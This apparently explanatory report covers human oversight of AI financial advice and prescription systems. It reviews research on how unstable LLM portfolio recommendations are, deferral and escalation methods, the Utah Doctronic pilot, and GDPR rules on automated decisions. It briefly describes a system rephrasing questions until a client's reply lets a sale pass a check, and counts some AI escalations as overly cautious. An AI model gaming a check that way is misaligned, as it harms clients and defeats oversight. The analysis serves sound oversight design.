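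Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most of the models, while income counted for very little. The effect was weaker in the newer GPT-5.4 family. For GPT-5.4 itself, risk tolerance carried about 55% of the weight in share allocations, and cash allocations depended most on the client's liquid assets. Requiring the models to search the web first reduced the concentration for some types of product, but it also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more alike across clients.

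High concentration isn't always a fault. The models' use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal, which is reasonable because one of the products is a college savings plan. There is also no agreed correct portfolio for any of the 1,000 clients, so the study can't measure how many received unsuitable advice. Ross and Lo argue that suitability depends on both willingness and capacity to take risk, and that an allocation based on stated tolerance reflects only willingness. They acknowledge that Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same reliance in a wider set of models, considered it broadly appropriate.

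The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A more cautious client should hold fewer shares than a bolder one in the same circumstances, but problems arise when circumstances differ. A 35-year-old with a secure salary and the invented client could both answer 8, and a generator that relies mostly on that answer will tend to offer them similar portfolios. Each portfolio would match what its owner said about risk, but the invented client might have to sell hers at a loss to pay for groceries. The written explanation may not reveal this, because a model can mention a client's age and income without using either to set the amounts.

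This problem predates language models. In 2017, the Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group pointed out that firms often asked a client many questions but used few of the answers to determine her profile. A firm can test for this by changing one fact at a time in an invented client's profile. If it moves the client's expense from 18 months away to 6 and the proposal stays the same, the generator probably isn't using the date, and the checker has to account for it instead.

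### The same client on another day

If a single answer has so much influence, the client needs to give it consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used data on people who had answered the same question twice. In a US household survey, 3,712 people chose one of four statements about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% chose a different statement the second time. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews and must have changed some minds, although the average answer barely moved. In a laboratory study in Basel and Berlin, with no crisis in between, 36% of 171 people changed their answer by at least two points on a 0-to-10 scale after six months.

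The researchers then took 800 of the US households and asked seven language models from five companies what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They asked twice, changing only the household's risk answer from the one given in 2007 to the one given in 2009. The recommended share moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, when households whose answer stayed the same were included, and by 24 to 35 points among those whose answer changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains little of the swing. For someone with €50,000 to invest, a 30-point swing would move €15,000 into or out of stocks.

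Some movement is right because the answer carries information. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat an answer *x* as the client's settled attitude *t* plus noise *e*, such as the effect of her mood that day. They assume the noise is unrelated to her attitude and to the facts in her profile. If she answers twice and the noise on the two occasions is also unrelated, the correlation between her answers equals the share of variation in answers due to attitude. In the US survey, this correlation (ρ) was 0.47, so the remaining 0.53 of the variation is attributed to noise.

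Age, education, income and wealth together predicted 0.21 of the variation (*R*²). Noise can't account for any of that 0.21, since it is unrelated to those facts, so all of it belongs to attitude. The adviser already has the facts, so the answer's own contribution is whatever they don't predict. That leaves 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 of attitude within 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 of total variation:

λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

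The best estimate of her attitude is therefore a third of the way from the rating typical of people in her circumstances to the rating she gave. Suppose people of the invented client's age and means typically answer 2, and the same one-third weight applies to her 10-point scale. Her answer of 8 would then suggest an attitude of about 4, because 2 + 0.33 × (8 − 2) ≈ 4.

The weight depends heavily on the reliability figure. If some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were real changes of attitude, 0.47 is too low. With a reliability of 0.57, the correlation from the laboratory study, the formula gives a weight of 0.46, and with 0.8 it gives 0.75. At 0.47, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as the formula would justify. At 0.8, the advice of six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's was statistically in line with the formula. These multiples also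 assume that a model shows its full response to attitude when the prompt describes the answer as very reliable, which nobody can verify. The swings are the stronger finding because they don't depend on the reliability figure or on this assumption.

### Warning the model or asking the client

One simple remedy is to add a line to the prompt saying that people often change their answer to the risk question. Bakshi and colleagues found that this reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the seven models, but mostly because the models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. The average recommendation for clients who had said they would take no financial risk rose from 4% to 22% in stocks. That is a serious error for a client who meant what she said, and she would have no way of knowing that the added line had caused it.

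The alternative is to ask her. The researchers tested this with 200 of the households, using each one's 2007 answer as the previous answer on file. In one version, the client gives a new answer one level away from the previous one, then explains that she misunderstood the statements and her attitude hasn't changed. In another, she gives the same new answer but says the change is deliberate. A good method should keep the previous answer in the first case and use the new one in the second.

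| Method | Average movement caused by a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The movement without a remedy is larger here than in the main experiment because every household's answer changed. The warning halved the effect of mistakes, but it also halved the response to real changes because the model could not tell the two apart. The model could distinguish them when it had the client's explanation. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked nearly as well as a conversation, so a firm could ask the question on an ordinary form and pass the reply to the generator.

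This test favored the method because the researchers wrote the clients' replies and made every one clear. Real clients may say that they aren't sure, or give whichever answer they think the adviser wants. The models also received the question ready-made, so the test doesn't show whether they would produce it when needed. A client who misunderstood the scale in the same way both times would have no discrepancy to explain.

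Asking more questions doesn't always help. When Bakshi and colleagues added clients' answers to three questions about particular investments, the advice became more cautious, but for most models it was no more stable relative to the differences between clients. Several questions that measure the same attitude should do better. By a standard formula, averaging the answers to three equally good questions would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, though the researchers didn't test this with the models. For returning clients, they suggest averaging past answers.

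A firm must also query ratings that seem too high as well as those that seem too low. Suppose 100 clients have mistakenly rated their risk tolerance too high and another 100 too low. If the system queries a rating only when it prevents a sale, it will correct many of the low ratings and leave the high ones alone. Clients' average recorded tolerance will rise although nobody's attitude has changed, and each correction will look reasonable on its own.

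### Profile changes that turn a block into a pass

Suppose the system blocks the five-year fund on Monday and explains that the client needs €30,000 in 18 months. On Tuesday, someone changes the date of the expense to 66 months away. The lock-up now ends before she needs the money, so the same fund passes. Her plans may have changed. But any honest explanation of a block also shows people what to edit, so she may have changed the date to get the fund approved, or an employee who earns commission on the fund may have suggested the new date.

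ESMA asks firms to guard against inducing clients to change their profiles so that an unsuitable product appears suitable. As an example of good practice, it describes procedures that detect profiles updated too often or soon after the previous change, especially in the days before a recommended investment. The firm would escalate such cases or report them to the relevant control function, such as its compliance team. The guidelines allow this check before or after the transaction, but a check afterwards comes too late if the client has bought a fund they can't sell for five years.

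The Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group supported closer scrutiny but objected to any presumption of bad faith. It argued that clients usually update their profiles when they meet an adviser, and often meet one because they are about to invest. Timing alone will therefore flag many honest changes, which is a good reason to look at what changed as well. A new job that alters income, savings and retirement date is more believable than a single edit to the field that caused the block, particularly if the new value only just passes.

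The system should hold the recommendation while a reviewer compares the two versions of the profile and asks what happened in between. An invoice or a letter about the postponed expense would settle the matter quickly. The firm should also check its own screens for messages such as "Raise your risk level to see more funds", which encourage the behaviour the procedure is meant to catch.

### What the client can settle and what needs a reviewer

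A client is the best source on what she wants and on many facts about her life. But the firm is responsible for deciding whether a product is suitable, even if she signs a disclaimer, and ESMA tells firms not to make her confirm that it is. So the system can ask when she needs the money, but "Do you agree that this fund suits you?" is not a useful clarifying question.

| Fault | The client can settle it if | A reviewer should take over if |
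|---|---|---|
| Missing information | She knows the fact and is willing to give it | She doesn't know it, or objects to the question |
| Out-of-date information | The change affects only future advice | The change makes an investment she already holds unsuitable |
| Contradictory answers | She misread a question and can correct it | The contradiction remains after she has replied |
| Unreliable answer | She explains a preference clearly and stands by it | Her answers keep changing, or she fails a knowledge test but wants the product anyway |
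| Change that reverses a block | She can't settle it on her own word | It affects a recommendation that the firm is about to release |

If the client won't disclose her income, a reviewer can't let the firm advise her on a product for which it needs that figure. But ESMA reports that some people find questions about income and assets intrusive and don't see why firms ask them, and a reviewer may be able to explain the reasons better than an error message does. A reviewer is also useful when someone else has a say over the money. If the client's husband owns half of the €80,000, she may not have the legal right to commit it all, however clear her answers are.

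One clarifying question about each contradiction is usually enough before escalation. If the system keeps rephrasing the question until her reply allows the sale, it is again retrying against an imperfect checker, with the client now producing the attempts. In some cases, the system should skip the question and go straight to a reviewer. For example, the caller who claimed to work for the 74-year-old client's bank would dictate the reply, whereas a reviewer can ring the client on a number the firm already holds.

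### Whether age or vulnerability should lower the threshold

ESMA says firms usually need more detailed information about potentially vulnerable clients, who could include older people, and about inexperienced clients seeking advice for the first time. The invented client falls into the second group whatever her age. The guidance covers how much a firm should find out about a client, but not whether a 62-year-old's case should go to a reviewer when an identical case from a 40-year-old would not.

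The argument for protection starts with the harm a mistake would do. A 35-year-old who loses €18,000 and saves €300 a month can replace the money in five years, but someone saving at the same rate with two years of work left would replace only €7,200. Illness, bereavement or pressure from a relative can also make it harder to judge a proposal, and an online questionnaire is poorly suited to detecting any of these. If a review takes two days and the money stays in a deposit account meanwhile, an unnecessary review does little harm.

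However, an age threshold casts suspicion on competent older clients. They have to wait longer and answer more personal questions than younger clients with the same finances, and the review may pressure them to choose something safer. Bakshi and colleagues make the related point that, in risk ratings, clients should state their own willingness to take risk. A firm that lowers an older woman's rating because women her age are usually cautious replaces her preference with other people's.

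Age is also a poor guide to whose profile is unreliable. In the 800 households, changing the risk answer moved the recommended stock share by an average of 20.4 points for people under 40, compared with 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' recommendations shifted more when they did. ESMA received many responses describing young investors as more drawn to speculative products, partly because of social media. Some of that appetite is reasonable, since a longer horizon gives them more time to recover from losses, but a review trigger that applied only to older clients would miss the young clients whose appetite for risk is not.

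It seems better to base the trigger for review on the circumstances that make age matter. These include living on the money or expecting to soon, committing a large share of it to something hard to reverse, and signs that someone else is answering for the client. A recent bereavement could also count, if the client chose to mention it. These circumstances can justify a lower threshold for review, but not for refusing what the client wants. A 70-year-old who understands the fund and could lose the whole sum without hardship should get the same answer as a 40-year-old in the same position, even if a reviewer has to confirm those facts first.

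## Deciding which failed cases go to a human

A firm must define a trigger, the condition that sends a case to a human reviewer. It can write triggers as rules or train a model on past cases to predict which ones a human should decide. Written rules are easy to explain and work from the first day. Learned triggers can use many facts at once, but training them requires records of what reviewers decided and whether those decisions were right.

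### Written triggers

Four written triggers cover most of the reasons for calling a human.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Escalate if the client could lose money she needs for housing or food | The profile may not show what she needs |
| Repeated failure | Escalate when a second proposal for the same purpose fails | One faulty rule can send hundreds of cases at once |
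| Irreversible action | Escalate if the client could not undo the purchase within a year | A trivial sum counts the same as her life savings |
| Client request | Escalate whenever she asks for a person | It misses clients who don't know they can ask |

The invented client's €60,000 proposal would meet the third rule the first time it failed, because she couldn't sell the fund for five years. A €500 proposal for the same fund would meet it too. The firm could exempt amounts below €5,000, but then the rule wouldn't cover a proposal for €4,999.

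Written rules are most useful against rare dangers. A model trained on 5,000 past cases may not have seen one where a caller dictated a 74-year-old's answers, so it can't learn from them that such a case needs a human. Someone who thinks of the danger beforehand can write a rule for it without any past examples.

### The triggers in Utah's prescription pilot

A service in Utah shows what a written list looks like in use. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI to process renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against it for a limited period. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of drugs covered at 191. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic,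 LLC* (2026) provides three routes to a human:

- A pharmacist can escalate any AI-generated renewal to a Doctronic physician.
- A patient can request review by a physician at any point.
- The system escalates automatically when clinical complexity exceeds a predetermined safety threshold, when it detects conflicting information, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication related to the medicine.

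The system also looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.

The first two routes work even when the AI misses a problem, which is a good reason to copy them. The automatic triggers are harder to judge because the agreement doesn't specify their thresholds. "Clinical complexity" might mean two chronic conditions or five, and nobody can test the rule without knowing which.

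The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the state's pilots in general, lists a mismatch in the patient's identity or record among the triggers for handing a case to a person. Under Doctronic's agreement, however, a patient whose identity or pill bottle the AI can't verify receives an email address for technical support. A physician couldn't safely renew a prescription for an unidentified person either, but someone with two days of heart tablets left may need a doctor before support staff can resolve a problem with a blurred photograph.

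In the first phase of the pilot, physicians reviewed the AI's approvals as well as its escalations, so it is possible to estimate what the triggers missed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's five-month figures. Applied to 1,000 requests, they give the following result:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
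| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65, because the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate (280 requests) | 193 | 87, because the escalation was overly cautious |

Physicians therefore saw a reason to pause in 258 cases, and the triggers caught 193 (about 75%). The other 65 renewals were not necessarily dangerous, since a physician who asks for a blood test may still renew afterwards. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that disagreements between the AI and clinicians ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic supplied that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than an independent one.

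Once a service stops reviewing approvals, cases like those 65 stop appearing in its records. The state originally let the pilot move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each medication group now needs 250 of its own. The change is sensible because 250 prescriptions spread over 191 drugs could include only one or two for a particular drug.

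### Chow's rule and the limits of confidence

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied a simpler trigger for decades, in which the system passes on any case it is unsure about. Chow's early work, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) dates to 1970, formalised the trade-off between making errors and declining to decide.

In its simplest form, the rule gives a correct decision a cost of 0, a wrong one a cost of 1, and rejection (declining to decide) a fixed cost *d*. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, deciding has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore reject the case if

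1 − *p* > *d*

Suppose a wrong decision costs €5,000 and passing the case to a reviewer costs €80. Then *d* is 80/5,000, or 0.016, and the system should decide alone only if its confidence is at least 98.4%.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, but many systems produce only a rough confidence score. Doku examines ranked decision systems, which put options in order, as a fund recommender does, and asks when setting aside decisions that score below a threshold makes the remaining ones more accurate. Raising the threshold never lowers their accuracy if there are no *inversion zones*, which are bands of scores where decisions are more accurate than those with higher scores.

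Suppose a firm has 100 recommendations in each of three bands. In the lowest band 60 are suitable, in the middle band 90, and in the top band 75. If the firm releases everything, 75% of the released recommendations are suitable. If it sends the lowest band to reviewers, the figure rises to 82.5%. If it sends the middle band as well, the figure drops back to 75%, and the reviewers have twice as much work.

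Doku tested thresholds on film recommendations, online shopping and clinical triage. They worked well when the system was uncertain because it had too little data, for instance about a new user, but much less well when conditions had changed over time. On film ratings split by date, a score based on the number of past observations led to three drops in accuracy as the threshold rose, which was no better than declining cases at random. Using disagreement among several models, or features that reflected how recent the data was, reduced the number of drops to one or two.

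An advice firm could easily make the same mistake. A system that counts observations would give a high score to a client with 15 years of records, even if she retired last month and most of those records date from when she earned a salary. The firm should check how recent the important facts are as well as how many it holds.

Training a model to recognise "exceptional" cases has a similar problem. Doku defined exceptions as cases where an earlier prediction had been far off, and trained a classifier to find them. In training, it ranked an exception above an ordinary case about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On later or otherwise different data, this fell to 61% or 62%. A trigger for unusual clients could become less accurate in the same way, so a firm would have to keep testing it on recent cases.

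### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, as if a reviewer were equally good at every case. Learning to defer instead trains a system to either decide a case itself or pass it to a human, based partly on how well that human does on similar cases. Madras and colleagues developed the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag added a training method with stronger mathematical guarantees in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard version.

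It has two parts. A predictor *h* proposes an answer for each case *x*, and a deferral rule *r* decides who settles it: the system if *r*(*x*) = 0, the human if *r*(*x*) = 1. Let *y* be the correct answer and *m* the human's answer. The aim is to choose *h* and *r* together so as to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + *r*(*x*) · 1(*m* ≠ *y*)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Each case adds one error if whoever decided it was wrong. The system's mistakes don't count on cases it hands over, and the human's mistakes don't count on cases the system keeps.

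The best rule is therefore for the system to defer when the human is at least as likely as the system to be right on the case. The system's confidence alone isn't enough to determine this. For example, suppose a firm has 100 cases involving pension transfers and 100 involving foreign tax, and its reviewer has time for only 100 of the 200.

| Type of case | System right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|
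| Pension transfer | 70% | 95% |
| Foreign tax | 55% | 50% |

The system is less sure about foreign tax, so a confidence threshold sends those cases to the reviewer. The firm then gets 70 + 50 = 120 cases right, fewer than the 125 it would get with no reviewer. If the firm sends her the pension transfers instead, it gets 95 + 55 = 150 right. The reviewer's accuracy on the cases she receives matters more than her overall accuracy.

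The two parts benefit from joint training because the predictor has limited capacity. If the reviewer is excellent at pension transfers, the predictor can give up some accuracy there to improve on foreign tax. A predictor trained without regard to the reviewer would divide its capacity between both. With unlimited data and capacity, joint training would have no advantage, because the best predictor would be the same either way.

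Training needs one further step, because the error count jumps between 0 and 1 and gives the usual algorithms no gradual slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag's solution adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training case, the system minimises

−log *P*(correct answer) − 1(*m* = *y*) · log *P*(defer)

Training always raises the score of the correct answer, and it also raises the score of "defer" if the human got the case right. The "defer" score therefore reflects how often the human succeeds on cases of that kind. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every other answer.

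A firm that buys its language model from another company usually can't retrain it, but it can still use a two-stage version, which leaves the predictor unchanged and trains a separate router to choose who decides. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes such a router, in which each expert can have a penalty for errors plus a fixed penalty for being consulted. The fixed penalty can represent a reviewer's time.

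Collecting the training data can take a lot of reviewers' time. Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case, including cases the system will later handle without an expert. If three reviewers each spent 12 minutes on each of 5,000 old cases, the work would take 3,000 hours. DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm queries at most one expert about each case, and in their experiments it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. If that reduction carried over to human reviewers, the firm would need under 1,200 hours, which is still a large project for a small adviser.

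### Reviewers who tire and cases that are hard for everyone

A reviewer's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. That is about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Mou and colleagues also found nine people labelling simple photographs who passed the dataset's attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of a session.

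The system adjusts for this by tracking whether the human's recent decisions were right and sending them fewer cases if their accuracy drops. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it consistently beat standard learning to defer. The human experts were simulated, though some simulations followed the accuracy curves of real people.

The method would be harder to apply to investment advice. A system learns how accurate the reviewer is only from the cases it sends her, and only after someone establishes the right answer. A second reader might confirm an X-ray reading the same day, but it could take years to discover that a five-year fund was unsuitable. A firm could get faster feedback by mixing in a few old cases with agreed answers. Breaks and a limit on consecutive cases are simpler measures that don't require a model.

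Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of uncertainty. They tested this on 500 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, deferring those with the longest reasoning to a human. When Qwen3 235B deferred 7.5% of the questions, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to 1%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when it deferred up to 20%. The method did not improve results for OpenAI's o3, so a firm can't assume that a sign of uncertainty in one model will work in another.

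The study assumed a human who answers every question instantly and perfectly, but its results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a real one would need to be. Without deferring, Qwen3 got about 14 of the 500 questions wrong. When it deferred 38 questions, its 1% error rate on the other 462 meant about 5 wrong answers, so it would have got about 9 of the deferred questions wrong and the other 29 right. A human who answered fewer than 29 of those 38 correctly would have made the overall result worse than not deferring at all, even though the error rate on the other 462 would still have been only 1%.

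Zellinger and Thomson also argue, in general terms, that a firm should choose the human with the lowest error rate on the difficult questions. For an advice firm, this may mean sending foreign tax cases to a tax specialist and leaving pension transfers to the general team. If no human does better than the system on a type of case, sending it for review only adds delay.

### Why a blocked recommendation needs a different calculation

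In learning to defer, the system's own answer goes ahead if the human doesn't step in. Here, the check has already blocked the recommendation, so without a review the client gets a refusal. Review can help her only if suitable advice exists, and it can harm her if the reviewer releases something unsuitable.

A firm should therefore escalate a blocked case if

*q* · *s* · *V* − (1 − *q*) · *e* · *L* > *c*

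The first term, the expected gain, is the product of *q*, the chance that suitable advice is possible for this client, *s*, the chance that the reviewer finds it, and *V*, its value to the client. The second term is the expected harm. If no suitable advice is possible, the reviewer releases something unsuitable with probability *e*, which causes a loss of *L*. The review costs *c*.

Suppose *q* is 0.3, *s* is 0.9, *V* is €800, *L* is €5,000 and *c* is €80. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.9 × €800 = €216. The expected harm depends on the reviewer's error rate:

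- If *e* is 0.05, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.05 × €5,000 = €175. The net benefit is €41, which is less than the €80 cost, so the firm should refuse.
- If *e* is 0.02, the expected harm is €70. The net benefit is €146, so the firm should escalate.

The decision whether to send a failed case to a human changes at a reviewer error rate of about 3.9%. A firm that has never tested its reviewers can't know whether their error rate is above or below that figure.

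Comparing accuracy alone would lead to the wrong decision here, because it counts a missed gain of €800 and a loss of €5,000 as one error each. Automatic refusal is correct for the 70% of clients for whom nothing suitable is possible. With an error rate of 5%, the reviewer would be right 93.5% of the time, because she would find suitable advice for 27% of clients and correctly refuse another 66.5%. Under an ordinary deferral rule, which compares only accuracy, the cases would therefore go to her.

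The same calculation changes how severity works as a trigger for review. Suppose the possible loss rises to €20,000 and the reviewer's error rate is 2%. The table compares a blocked recommendation with one that passed the check and that the firm would release without review. Suppose also that 2% of passing recommendations are unsuitable and that the reviewer wrongly stops 10% of suitable ones.

| Possible loss | Benefit of reviewing a blocked case, before the €80 cost | Benefit of reviewing a passing case, before the €80 cost |
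|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €146 | €20 |
| €20,000 | −€64 | €314 |

A larger possible loss makes review more valuable when the firm would otherwise release the recommendation. If the firm has already blocked it, a larger possible loss strengthens the case for letting the refusal stand, because the refusal already protects the client from that loss. A rule that escalates every severe case would therefore send some blocked recommendations to review even though the expected harm to the client from doing so is greater than the expected gain.

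This reasoning holds only if refusal is safe. For a patient who needs an antibiotic for a chest infection, *V* includes the harm that treatment prevents, and it may be large enough to justify almost any review cost. The formula doesn't fit the 74-year-old whose caller is dictating her answers, because the reviewer's job there is to protect her from the caller. A written trigger should send such cases to a human regardless of the calculation, as it should when a client asks for a person after the firm has told her she can.

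Repeated failure lowers *q*. With *q* at 0.15 and the 2% error rate, the net benefit drops to €23 and refusal is the better choice. Once the system reaches the retry limit and stops, this calculation determines whether a human should take over.

Firms can estimate *q* from the same sample of refused cases that shows whether the system refuses too often. For a rough comparison from medicine, physicians in Utah considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, which suggests that renewal was appropriate in at least about that share. The true share is probably higher, since some of the other patients would have had their prescriptions renewed after a test.

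The estimate of *q* doesn't have to be exact. With the other figures unchanged, escalation is worthwhile when *q* is above 22% if the reviewer's error rate is 2%, or above 34% if it is 5%. If experts' estimates of *q* range from 40% to 60%, the firm can escalate without resolving the disagreement.

### When cases outnumber reviewers

Suppose a firm produces 2,000 recommendations a day, 6% of them fail the check, and each review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing all 120 failed cases would take 24 hours of reviewer time each day. If each reviewer can do six hours of casework a day, four reviewers have exactly enough time.

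In practice, four would not be enough. Cases arrive in bursts, and time that a reviewer spends waiting on a quiet morning isn't available in a busy afternoon. For one reviewer, with cases arriving at random and review times that vary widely, a textbook formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × average review time

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time taken up by cases.

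| Share of time in use | Average wait for a 12-minute review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |

Reviewers who share a single queue can keep waits shorter than this, but waits still rise steeply near full capacity. A fifth reviewer would bring the firm down to 80% of capacity. Even then, if the failure rate rose from 6% to 8%, the reviewers would have 32 hours of work a day and only 30 hours to do it, so the backlog would grow by ten cases a day.

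When a firm doesn't have time to review every case, ranking cases by net benefit per minute of review is better than ranking them by net benefit alone, which favours long cases. Suppose a complicated pension case is worth €300 and takes an hour, while six simpler cases are worth €100 each and take ten minutes each. Reviewing the six simpler cases brings €600 in the same hour.

When reviewers are fully booked, each review costs more than the €80 for the reviewer's time and overheads, because it also displaces another case. If reviewing that case is worth €200, the client whose review is worth €146 should not take its place.

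The ranking should consider how waiting affects a case. The invented client can wait until Thursday, but a patient might run out of tablets tonight. A separate queue for urgent cases deals with this. The ordinary queue also needs a maximum wait, since new cases could otherwise keep overtaking a low-ranked client for months. When a client reaches that limit, or the firm can see that she will, the firm should promptly refuse the case, explain why and tell her where else she can get advice.

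Giving reviewers longer shifts is a risky alternative. If it raised their error rate from 2% to 5%, the example case would no longer be worth escalating, and the extra hours would be spent on reviews that weren't worth doing.

A firm may also be tempted to loosen its escalation triggers, because fewer escalations save money and look like progress. In Utah, companies must treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. An advice firm could similarly avoid tying anyone's bonus to the number of cases that reach a human.

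### How thresholds and rankings can disadvantage some groups

A threshold that improves the average can make things worse for a minority. Suppose a firm releases recommendations that score above a threshold and sends the others to reviewers. Of its 1,000 clients, 900 have lived in the country for decades and 100 have arrived recently, with pensions and tax records from abroad. These figures are invented:

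| Threshold | Released to long-term residents | Released to recent arrivals | Overall share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 800, of which 95% are suitable | 50, of which 80% are suitable | 94% |
| 95 | 700, of which 97% are suitable | 20, of which 75% are suitable | 96% |

Raising the threshold improves the overall figure, but the recommendations that recent arrivals receive without review get worse. The share of recent arrivals waiting for a reviewer also rises from 50% to 80%, compared with 22% of long-term residents. The scores of recent arrivals contain an inversion zone that doesn't show in the combined scores because the other group is larger. To find such problems, a firm has to run Doku's test on each group separately.

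Whether more frequent deferral helps recent arrivals depends on the reviewers. Reviewers who understand foreign pensions may give these clients better advice than anyone else gets, but otherwise the clients wait longer for an answer that is no better. Mou and colleagues report that the original work by Madras and colleagues showed that taking the human's strengths and biases into account can improve both fairness and accuracy, compared with a fixed rejection rule. That is evidence against relying on the system's confidence alone, although it doesn't show how large the difference would be in investment advice.

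The escalation formula can itself keep some clients from getting a review they need. If reviewers have rarely found suitable products for recent arrivals, perhaps because they seldom looked, the firm's estimate of *q* for these clients will be low. The system will then refuse them without review, so nobody will discover that the estimate was wrong. The firm can catch such errors by sending a small random sample of the refused cases to a reviewer. If it refuses 30 cases a day without review, checking three of them would take 36 minutes a day.

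Ranking by money also favours wealthy clients. An extra 1% return is worth €8,000 on savings of €800,000 but €80 on savings of €8,000, so the richer client comes first, even though the smaller sum may matter more to the person who receives it. A firm can correct for this by measuring *V* and *L* against what each client needs to live on, so that losing a month's rent counts as a serious loss even when the amount is small.

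## Laws and regulators that require human review

The escalation formula lets a firm refuse a client without human review when a review would probably cost more than it is worth. The law sometimes removes that choice. It may give a person the right to contest an automated decision, require a human to make certain decisions, or require a firm to supervise its system. All three are called "human oversight", but the duties fall on different people at different times.

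| Legal idea | Who must act | When | Does a failed internal check trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to contest an automated decision | The organisation responsible for the decision | After a decision with serious effects, if the person objects | Only if the failure leads to such a decision, such as a refused loan |
| Duty to have a human decide | A qualified person, such as a doctor | Before the decision takes effect | Yes, if the failure would otherwise become a denial that the law covers |
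| Duty to supervise a system | The firm and its managers | For as long as the system is in use | One failure rarely does, but a pattern of failures may require action |

None of these laws or regulators clearly requires anyone to review the hypothetical client's blocked €60,000 proposal. She would have a much stronger claim to human review if a bank's software had refused her a loan.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

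The best-known right to contest an automated decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the result. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that safeguards are necessary even when an exception applies.

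The hardest condition to judge is usually the significant effect. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a declined loan qualifies. Blocking the fund probably doesn't, because the client still has her €80,000, never asked for that fund, and could get advice from another firm right away. There is some room for argument because the leading judgments concern credit checks. A system that managed her portfolio and sold her holdings without her approval would be more likely to qualify.

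Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice explain how the right works when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. If that were true, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

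In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

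This matters to any organisation that buys its checks from a vendor. If a lender's employee rejects every applicant who scores below 600 without looking at anything else, the vendor's score determines the outcome, even though the employee issues the rejection. A suitability score could raise the same problem if the result affected the client seriously enough.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not, because few people could understand it. If the company claims that the explanation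 would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

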